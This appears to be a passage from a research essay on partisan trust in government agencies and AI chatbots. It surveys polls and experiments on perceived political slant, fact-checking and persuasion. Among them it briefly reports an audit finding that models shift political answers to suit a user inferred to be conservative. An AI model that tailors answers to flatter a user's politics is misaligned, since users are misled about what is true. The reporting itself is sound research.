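A new administration usually changes an agency's policies as well as its leaders, so polls can't easily separate the effects of the two. One unusual exception involved the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which under Trump allowed growers to spray citrus trees with antibiotics to fight citrus greening, a disease that is devastating the crop. When opponents challenged the policy in court, the EPA under Biden defended it with the same scientific evidence.

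Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used this case in an experiment with 5,566 Democrats. Everyone read about the disease and the spraying. Four-fifths also read about the risks that opponents had raised and the EPA's reasons for thinking those risks were small. Everyone in this group read the same scientific arguments, but half saw them attributed to the EPA under Biden, with a photo of him, and half to the EPA under Trump, with a photo of him.

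Among participants who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6% wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's. Control by the out-party cut support by 7.5 percentage points, or 26%, and lowered trust in the EPA's scientific evaluation. Participants could also divide a $1 bonus between themselves and a nonpartisan group that opposed the spraying. Those who read about Trump's EPA gave away 39.4% of it, and those who read about Biden's gave away 34.3%.

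Reading about the risks affected support for the spraying more than the president's name did. In the control group, which read about neither the risks nor the EPA's response, 46.9% wanted the spraying to stay legal. Support was much lower among Democrats who had read the objections, even when their own party's administration said the spraying was safe.

The distrust also had little effect on what people were willing to buy. Three days later, in a survey that looked unrelated, the researchers offered participants a gift card that could only be spent on orange juice. The Trump group valued it at $1.69 on average and the Biden group at $1.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment did change their behavior, but they could easily get vaccine information from sources other than *Nature*.

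A Democrat might reasonably have suspected Trump's appointees of leaving out inconvenient evidence. That suspicion would have been wrong here, but each participant read about only one administration and had no reason to know that the other had made the same case. People could reason similarly about an AI system whose owner is close to one party.

An agency would find it hard to keep the president out of news coverage of its regulations. Burnitt and colleagues searched television news transcripts from 2009 to 2024 for mentions of regulation by federal agencies. In 37% of cases, the program also named the president's administration within the same 15 seconds. The experiment can't show whether Republicans would react as strongly to a Democratic president, because the recruitment website had too few Republican participants.

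### Scientists and the people who run their agencies

Confidence in scientists has been much steadier than trust in the agencies that employ some of them. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests (Kennedy and Kikuchi 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). The gap has been about this size in every Pew survey since 2021.

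The partisan gap in confidence in scientists opened during the pandemic. Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since. It did not recover when Trump returned to office, although their trust in federal agencies did. Democrats' confidence held up, even as the share of them who thought the United States was losing ground in science rose by 28 points in two years. So party control of the government can explain much of the movement in trust in agencies, but not the gap in confidence in scientists.

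The public also distinguishes between an agency's scientists and its leaders. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that 67% of Americans were confident that career scientists at the CDC, NIH and FDA were providing trustworthy public health information, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Confidence in the CDC was between the two, at 60%, which suggests that people had both groups in mind when they judged the agency. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the center's director, told Scientific American that people seemed to have noticed a possible discrepancy between what the scientists would say and what the leaders were saying.

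This distinction only partly protects other institutions. The Harvard and de Beaumont poll found that trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% in a year, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, although the federal government does not appoint their leaders. The damage to *Nature* had similarly spread to American scientists, though to a much smaller degree.

### Changed advice or changed control

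Democrats have trusted the CDC under a Republican president before. In March 2020, more than three years into Trump's first term, roughly 85% of people in both parties trusted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. People may rally around a health agency at the start of an epidemic, so trust was probably higher than usual. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Republican president is enough to turn Democrats against the agency.

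The timing of the recent fall in trust strengthens the case that the change of control contributed to it. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) reports that Democrats' trust stayed high throughout Biden's presidency and began to decline in Trump's second term. It fell from 88% in 2023 to roughly 70% by April 2025, 64% in September and 55% in January 2026. More than half of this 33-point fall came before the changes to the childhood vaccine schedule began in October 2025.

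That early drop still does not isolate the effect of party, because KFF asks about vaccine information and the new health secretary was well known for his views on vaccines. Some Democrats may have been expecting bad advice rather than reacting to the party in charge. This could also explain why 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC's recommendations in March 2025, when Harvard and de Beaumont asked about health in general.

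The later fall is easier to connect to advice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that public confidence in the CDC dropped to roughly its present level in December 2025, the month of the hepatitis B decision. The center's next reading, in August 2026, was 61%, compared with 72% in September 2024. In KFF's January poll, 80% of Democrats who had heard about the new vaccine schedule said it made them trust health agencies less. But people are not very good at identifying why their opinions changed. When Harvard and de Beaumont asked Democrats about the new leaders instead, 85% said the leaders had made them trust the agencies less.

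If party control alone explained the changes in trust, Republicans, whose party had taken control, should have gained roughly as much trust as Democrats lost. That happened with the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC. Kiley and Cerda found that favorable opinions of the department rose by 18 points among Republicans and fell by 21 among Democrats. But in the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, Republicans' trust in the CDC rose by only 4 points while Democrats' fell by 58.

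The comparison is slightly unfair because the first of those polls took place two months after Trump's inauguration, when some Republicans may already have come to trust the agency more. In 2026, 52% of Republicans recalled trusting the CDC before he took office. Even if they remembered accurately, their trust rose by only 15 points. In KFF's polls, Republican trust rose from 40% in 2023 to 51% in April 2025, then fell to 43% by January. The samples are small, but Democratic control can't explain the fall, since Republicans were still in power.

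Opinions on the federal dietary guidelines, which the administration also revised, show that people can accept advice from agencies they distrust. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 37% of Democrats supported the changes overall, compared with 83% of Republicans. Yet 89% of Democrats supported the recommendation to avoid or sharply limit added sugar and highly processed food. Only 44% supported the advice to consume more beef and whole milk, so their objection to the package was partly about its content. Most people already have a view about sugar and can agree with the government's advice without trusting the government, whereas few can judge for themselves when a newborn should have a hepatitis B vaccine.

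Based on the KFF evidence, I would guess that the change of control explains at most about half of the CDC's loss of trust among Democrats, and that changed advice and the turmoil at the agency explain most of the rest. The division is partly artificial because the new leaders changed the advice. Some agencies under the same president kept the approval of both parties. In August 2025, 75% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats had a favorable opinion of the National Weather Service, whose forecasts anyone can check the next day.

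Parents can't check vaccine advice that way, but they can compare the CDC with other experts. After the CDC changed its hepatitis B recommendation, the American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending the vaccine for all newborns. When the Annenberg center asked people which advice they would accept if the two disagreed, 42% chose the academy's and 11% the CDC's. If the academy is right, people who now trust the CDC less have good reason to, and better public relations would not be a good way to regain their trust.

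## How far each party trusts AI systems now

In the summer of 2026, Americans trusted AI chatbots even less than they trusted federal agencies for information about the government. AP-NORC asked 1,036 adults how much they trusted each of 15 sources. Only 7% trusted chatbots "a great deal" or "quite a bit", the lowest figure on the list, though sampling error could explain the difference from businesses, at 9%. Another 22% trusted chatbots a moderate amount, so 29% had at least moderate trust in them, compared with 44% for federal agencies.

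AI doesn't have a reputation for neutrality, even though it belongs to neither party. In the same poll, 39% of respondents said they would be very or extremely likely to consider something factual if it came from a nonpartisan source, but only 9% said the same about something an AI bot had verified.

### Republicans and Democrats

AP-NORC did not publish these answers by party, but other pollsters have asked similar questions. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people by Washington University in St. Louis. Twelve percent trusted political information from chatbots "most of the time" or "just about always", and the share was about one in ten among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The parties differed much more on newspapers, television and radio, which were trusted by over half of Democrats and about a quarter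 of Republicans.

*Poll* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people for the news service The Center Square, found a small gap between the parties in trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Overall, 57% of voters answered "not very much" or "not at all". The article reports that 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted AI "a great deal", but those figures almost certainly include people who chose a milder answer, because adding them to the 57% accounts for nearly everyone and leaves no room for a sizable middle category. The 5-point gap is also near the limit of what chance could produce in samples of about 900 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats.

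Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked 1,000 adults in March whether they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a midterm candidate.

| Survey | Answer counted | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | Trusts chatbots' political information at least most of the time | about 10% | about 10% |
| The Center Square | Trusts AI for accurate, unbiased political information | 39% | 34% |
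| Verasight | Comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 41% | 37% |

The levels of trust differ mostly because the polls word their questions differently. Someone who believes a chatbot about tax rates but not about immigration might say she trusts it "a fair amount" but not "most of the time". AP-NORC's figure rises from 7% to 29% if "a moderate amount" counts as trust. Results also change when a poll asks about factual accuracy instead of trust. In AP-NORC's polling, 16% said AI chat programs' results are always or often based on facts, nearly the same as the 18% who said so of media reporting. Yet about three times as many people trusted national newspapers and television networks as trusted chatbots.

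People also trust AI less with moral questions. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI in general at least a fair amount, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats. In another YouGov survey a few weeks later, 32% trusted AI to make unbiased decisions and 23% trusted it to make ethical ones.

None of these polls shows a partisan gap close to the 41-point one over whether fact-checkers favor one side. But with 12% trust in chatbots overall, two parties of equal size could differ by at most 24 points, and only if nobody in one of them trusted chatbots. Where a gap does appear, Republicans are more trusting. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) found that seeing AI as a threat lowered trust more among liberals than among conservatives. Democrats have also become more skeptical of AI companies.

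### Rising use without much trust

Many people use chatbots despite low trust in them. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and roughly a quarter used them daily. AP-NORC found that daily use as a source of information nearly doubled in two years, from 6% to 11%. Since only 7% of adults trusted chatbots highly for information about the government, at least a third of those daily users did not trust them that much. The gap between use and trust is wider for social media, which 42% of adults used daily for information about the government and 12% trusted highly.

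Part of the explanation is that people mostly use chatbots for other things, most commonly searching for information and doing tasks at work. When Pew surveyed 5,273 adults shortly before the midterms, only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Shin found that even among people who had gotten political information from a chatbot in the past week, only a third had looked for it.

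People can also use a source without trusting it, by checking its claims. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Of those who ever did, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They evidently found the answers useful anyway, perhaps as a second opinion. In Verasight's survey, 24% of adults said they used chatbots to fact-check something they had seen or heard.

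Voters who would never consult ChatGPT about a ballot measure may still rely on an AI system's account of it, because search engines now often put an AI summary above the results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read these summaries. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check news about the midterms, 37% said an internet search and only 4% said a chatbot.

Trust may also be starting to catch up with use. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of adults with little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the share who were very or extremely confident rose only from 5% to 9%. Chen and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more for political information. Using it may have increased their trust, or they may have used it more because they already trusted it.

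### What readers see in the answers

Stated trust depends partly on what people have heard about AI. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford instead measured how people react to AI answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their political slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports a total of 180,126 judgments, or about 18 per person.

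Comparing answers in pairs helps because people mean different things by "slanted". A reader who finds nearly everything too left-wing can still tell which of two answers about school vouchers leans further left. The researchers also removed the models' names, so nobody could mark down an answer because of who owned the company. The results therefore describe the text of the answers, not how people react when they know they are reading Grok or ChatGPT.

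Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a left lean in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in models from seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. They judged OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral; OpenAI's perceived lean was four times Google's. They rated models from Musk's xAI the second most slanted, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

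One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should be abolished because human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged this answer left-leaning. They considered an answer from Google's Gemini neutral because it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

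The researchers repeated the study with the major models available in late summer 2025. This time readers placed Grok furthest to the left and saw a noticeable left lean in every major model except Gemini. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five models he shows. In the Beirut experiment, by contrast, each side thought the same news programs favored the other. If Democrats had judged the chatbots that way, they would have seen a right-wing slant.

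Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had judged unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that repeats their own politics. That is good news for anyone building an advisor for both parties, but readers rated both slant and quality, and someone who agrees with an answer may call it good and also fail to notice its slant. Readers also preferred answers that the researchers had made more neutral by changing the models' instructions, which is stronger evidence.

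Republicans see more of a left lean in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, yet they trust AI at least as much. Source updating would predict less trust among Republicans. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that most people have seen few of these answers. In Verasight's survey, 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. AI is also not widely seen as liberal. *Voters are using AI to fact check*, a newsletter article on polling by the Rainey Center, reports that about half of voters thought AI tools were biased and that 40% of those, or about a fifth of all voters, thought the bias was liberal. If limited exposure is the reason, Republicans' trust could fall as more of them ask chatbots about politics.

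### Measurements of newer models

AI companies have since replaced the models in both runs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of how readers from both parties rate the models of 2026. The best-known recent test, published in The Washington Post in June, looked at whether chatbots gave arguments from one side or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was in between, at 43% left-only. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Grok 4.3 gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model, but gave left-only answers even more often. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made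 left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

These percentages depend heavily on how the testers asked the questions. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the test that removed these conditions one at a time. The last step also dropped questions on which one party's supposed position was unpopular with its own voters, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources.

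| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Rerun without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Rerun without the instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

An answer can present both sides and still favor one. Under a stricter standard, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers in the rerun showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. AI models did most of the scoring, with some checks by hand, and Hall had found that AI scores often differ from the public's. The rerun therefore gives good reason to doubt the Post's 80% figure, but it can't show how slanted voters would find the same answers.

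How much a chatbot's answers slant may also depend on the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on three political questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. But their answers shifted a good deal when the researchers told them the user was a conservative Republican. A Republican who has revealed his politics to a chatbot may therefore see less of a left lean than the readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study did.

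Evidence from Switzerland also suggests that a chatbot's political lean depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 models with Swiss parties. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, all 66 gave answers closer to the left's than to the right's. When the researchers asked the models to vote on specific ballot proposals, using voters' information booklets, their positions were closer to the center. An advisor's general opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how it would judge a particular bill.

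### Slanted answers and accurate ones

Readers' ratings can't settle whether a chatbot is biased. Questions such as whether to keep the death penalty depend on values, so there is no correct answer to compare the chatbot's with. A neutral rating means only that the answer was near the middle of American readers' opinions, which changes over time. The LessWrong post points out that most Republicans used to be proud to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a chatbot that kept giving the same answer would have looked increasingly left-wing as the party changed its position. The middle also differs between countries. Support for public health care may sound liberal in Houston, but many conservatives in Toronto and London share it.

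Readers may see even correct answers to factual questions as slanted. Few Republicans expected the 2025 tax and spending law to increase the deficit, so a chatbot that repeated the CBO's projection of an increase would probably have looked left-leaning to many of them, even if the projection was right. To get both parties to rate the chatbot neutral, a developer might have to make its answer vaguer or less accurate.

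Hall accepts this limit. He told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. He gave an example of neutrality taken too far from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society and Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide.

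Westwood, Grimmer and Hall deliberately chose contentious questions with no clear right answer. The ratings they collected therefore can't show how readers would judge a cost estimate, which is the larger gap in the evidence for an AI policy advisor. Hall planned to study questions where the facts are clear, and he suspected that readers might see bias even when a chatbot simply told them the facts.

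## Experiments on AI verdicts and accusations of bias

People who tell pollsters they don't trust chatbots may still prefer one to a person from the other party. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* describes three studies of how people choose whom to ask for information. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In the second, 284 people did a political fact-checking task with a reward at stake. They preferred AI to an adviser from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations, and to one from their own party by 0.23, even though they recognized the advisers were equally competent.

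Group loyalty can explain why people preferred AI to advisers from the other party, but not why they preferred it to advisers from their own. Laura Globig, one of the researchers, suggests that participants were aware of possible human biases. The third study supports this. When 277 people sorted shapes, a task unrelated to politics, they still preferred AI to an adviser from the opposing group, by 0.19 standard deviations, but not to one from their own.

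The researchers also modeled how people made these choices. People accumulated evidence against the partisan advisers while deciding, and their preference for AI did not seem to come from an initial liking for it. AI's advantage may therefore exist largely because people have nothing to hold against it. If so, a politician could remove that advantage by giving people a reason to distrust AI.

In a related experiment, Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor had participants read a false Twitter post that blamed one party for some misdeed, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. Participants then read a fact-check that refuted the post, citing either human scientists or AI. Partisans tend to dislike corrections that clear the other side, and rated them as less credible in an earlier experiment with 645 Americans, summarized by the Institute for Public Relations. University of Florida's *Don’t Believe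 Everything You Read Online* reports that this bias was weaker in Moon and Kahlor's experiment when the fact-check cited AI.

AI seems to have no such advantage when people choose what news to read. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had 2,011 Americans choose among news stories. Participants strongly preferred sources that shared their politics, and attributing a story to AI did not make them more likely to choose it. This held for both polarizing and non-polarizing issues, regardless of what participants thought of AI beforehand.

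The results may differ because the fact-checking participants had a reward at stake, whereas a reader choosing a news story loses nothing by picking a congenial outlet. People will probably use AI policy advisors both with and without something at stake. A legislative aide who would be embarrassed by a wrong figure has a reason to look for a neutral source, but a voter looking for something to post about the other party does not.

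### Warnings that ChatGPT favors the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond to an AI system when they have a reason to distrust it. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence, so every participant heard a verdict against their own belief.

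Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- a blank waiting screen, for the control group;
- a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than as the final word on contested issues;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed, which might bias its answers;
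- the same partisan warning, plus facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

The researchers chose different facts about Altman for Republicans and Democrats, all of them true. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and given $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and they saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photo of him with Trump at the White House.

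In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read the partisan warning, and by 0.86 points (28% less than in the control group) among those who also read about Altman. The general warning made almost no difference. In the control group, 34.4% of participants stopped agreeing with the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

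Even the strongest warning left more than 70% of ChatGPT's effect in place. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, Paul Manafort's attack on the FBI likewise weakened the fact-check's effect without eliminating it.

Adding facts about Altman to the warning about training data made little difference, so an accusation of bias can work without being tied to a familiar political figure. It also worked on both parties. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The partisan warnings increased this suspicion in both parties and left no significant difference between them. The warnings' effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, though this could be due to chance, and it was no greater among strong partisans than among weak ones. Democratic leaders could probably damage an AI system's standing with their voters as much as Republican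 leaders could with theirs.

### Why the warnings worked

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. If they had simply stopped taking it seriously, they would probably have typed less or dismissed its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how argumentative participants were by having an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more. They interpret the result as motivated reasoning, which would fit Little and Nunnari's finding that people handle evidence less fairly when they have to argue a side. But someone who sensibly suspects an adviser of bias will also question it more closely, and the transcripts can't show which explanation is right.

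It is also unclear how much the party label mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger effect from a warning that mentioned no party. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against participants' views, on housing policy in one and on one of fifteen political questions in the other. Some participants first read that AI models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Such warnings cut the change in participants' opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue made no measurable difference.

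DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning may have failed because it described bias as a flaw designers were trying to fix. Orchinik and Rand's warning described a possible attempt to manipulate the reader, which is a better reason to resist. The topics may also have mattered, because most of Orchinik and Rand's questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so a participant could discount the chatbot's case without rejecting an expert consensus.

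Part of the effect of the partisan warnings may therefore have come from distrust of a slanted adviser, whichever party it favored. DiGiuseppe and Robison could have tested this by telling another group of participants that ChatGPT leaned toward the participants' own party. If that group had also resisted, it would suggest that people discount any adviser they think is slanted. If only the out-party warning had an effect, party loyalty would be the better explanation.

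Knowing that a message comes from AI does not seem to provoke this resistance. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI labels did not make messages about policies such as geoengineering and drug importation less persuasive.

### Damage beyond the conversation

The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also changed people's views of AI more generally. It lowered their trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, their willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.20, and their support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24.

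The last of these results matters most for AI policy advisors. Trust in chatbots fell only slightly, but people became noticeably less willing to let politicians consult them. An accusation of bias may therefore reduce an AI advisor's legitimacy more than it reduces trust in the advisor. A voter might keep asking ChatGPT about taxes but object to a senator doing the same, perhaps because a senator's mistakes affect everyone.

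Orchinik and Rand's warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect people from manipulation without making them distrust AI in general. But the effects on general trust were small in both studies, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Participants in both studies answered these questions right after a single conversation. A real campaign against an AI system would repeat the accusation for months, and the system's defenders would answer it. Neither experiment can show whether the effect would grow or fade.

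### Chatbots with known politics

Most chatbots carry a company's name. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested whether that name matters. They showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and by Perplexity, a chatbot that also answers questions on X. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided by party, while reactions to Perplexity did not.

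Grok's answers can't explain this, because readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, who couldn't see the models' names, placed Grok furthest to the left. Its owner, Elon Musk, is well known to be on the right, and people who see Grok's name are judging him as well as the answer. A chatbot could therefore divide the parties even if its developer made every answer perfectly balanced.

Renault and colleagues also analyzed nearly 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. Although Grok's owner is on the right, both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Human fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary users had shown a similar pattern. Users of both parties also asked more often about Republicans' posts, which further increased Republicans' share of the inaccurate ratings.

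He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built chatbots with deliberate political leanings. Their left-leaning bot could search only left-leaning news sites and was told to reflect left-wing principles, and their right-leaning bot had the opposite sources and instructions. Both cited fact-checkers such as Snopes where they could. The 705 American participants saw examples of each bot's news sources and color-coded citations in its answers, and most of them correctly inferred which way it leaned.

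Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, then asked a bot about each headline and rated it again. Participants used both bots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust in the headlines.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
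| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the bots' verdicts even when they saw the bot as politically distant from themselves. The bot's politics made a clear difference only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that favored the side a participant opposed. When a bot correctly confirmed such a headline, participants' trust in the bot rose less if it seemed politically distant than if it seemed fairly moderate. Source updating predicts this, because a conservative has little reason to believe a left-wing bot that confirms good news for the left.

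These results are more reassuring than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, probably because the verdicts were easier to accept. Few people have a firm opinion about a recent headline they may never have seen, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had all just said they agreed with the misconception. Participants in He and colleagues' study also got no warning that the bots might be biased against them and had to work it out from lists of news sites.

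Less reassuringly, people across party lines relied on the bots' verdicts even when the verdicts were wrong. When a bot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the bot correctly called it true. The bots were right at least 80% of the time, but participants were evidently not good at spotting the errors.

When people could choose a bot, most chose the one on their own side. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the source-selection studies, in which people preferred AI to their own side, because those studies offered AI as an alternative to partisans, while He and colleagues offered only partisan AI. Including a neutral bot would have shown whether people wanted a bot that agreed with them or were settling for the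 less objectionable of two slanted ones.

An earlier experiment found AI fact-checks much less useful. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, with or without fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The AI fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks added 18 percentage points to the gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones they believed.

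The old model's answers explain much of this failure. Human fact-checks helped mainly by persuading people to believe true headlines, but ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones. It was unsure about 13 and called the other 4 false. Seeing its verdict reduced belief in those four by about 13 points, so people were paying attention to it. Results from models of that generation are weak evidence of how people would respond to a more accurate one.

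### Progressives, Republicans and AI fact-checks

Two studies seem to disagree about whose minds AI fact-checks can change. *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, from the Leeds School of Business, describes research by Jason Thatcher, Guohou Shan and Sunil Wattal in which AI outperformed human fact-checkers mainly among progressives. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) found that AI labels worked better on Republicans than labels from independent fact-checkers.

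| | Leeds School of Business | Hegemann |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 370 social media users in the US and Britain, progressive and conservative | 1,209 American Republicans |
| Posts | True and false news from 2020 and 2022 | Invented posts endorsing real statements by Trump |
| Main outcome | Whether people believed the post | Whether people reacted to, reposted or commented on it |
| AI compared with human fact-checkers | Better among progressives, about equal among conservatives | Better |

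The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. They conflict only over whether conservatives respond better to AI than to human fact-checkers. Thatcher and his colleagues found that AI did about as well as humans with conservatives. Hegemann recruited no Democrats, so her experiment can't show that AI works better on Republicans than on anyone else.

The small sample could explain some of that. On average, the labels in Hegemann's experiment reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. The advantage of one kind of label over another is probably about that size, and a study with 370 participants from two countries, only some of whom were conservative, could easily miss it.

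The outcomes also differ. A Republican may still believe a post labeled "false" but not repost it because doing so could embarrass him. If so, Hegemann's result would reflect caution rather than persuasion. Her participants also saw posts that appeared to come from other Republicans and quoted their party's leader, which may have made them especially suspicious of a human fact-checker's motives.

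The studies' dates probably matter most. The older study used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Hegemann cites research from 2020 in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. By 2025, chatbots were familiar, and Mark Zuckerberg had publicly accused Meta's own fact-checkers of bias. AI's standing among Republicans may have improved partly because human fact-checkers had lost credibility with them.

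If so, AI's lead could disappear even if the content of the fact-checks stayed the same. Republicans in Hegemann's study did not reliably change their behavior in response to independent fact-checkers, so AI was compared against a weak baseline. A 2023 study that Hegemann cites found no significant difference between fact-checking organizations, crowds and AI in the general American population. The evidence suggests that AI labels now do at least as well as human ones with Republicans, but it doesn't show that AI labels persuade one party more than the other.

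### Trust after repeated unwelcome verdicts

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people believed a verdict, and most lasted less than an hour. An AI policy advisor would give the same people verdicts for years. A short experiment could be misleading because people can learn about an arbiter from its verdicts, as Ray, the right-leaning voter, does in the example.

Suppose Ray thinks an AI system is less likely to be slanted than a human arbiter. He gives it a 0.9 probability of being honest and a 0.05 probability of leaning each way, and everything else in the example stays the same. Three verdicts in a row suit the left.

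| Ray's belief that the source is honest | Human arbiter | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After one unwelcome verdict | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| After two | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After three | 0.16 | 0.30 |

After the AI system's first verdict, Ray trusts it more than he trusted the human arbiter before any verdicts. An experiment that stopped there would suggest that AI avoids the problem. After two more verdicts, he thinks the system is probably biased. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reputation for neutrality can delay a loss of trust without preventing it.

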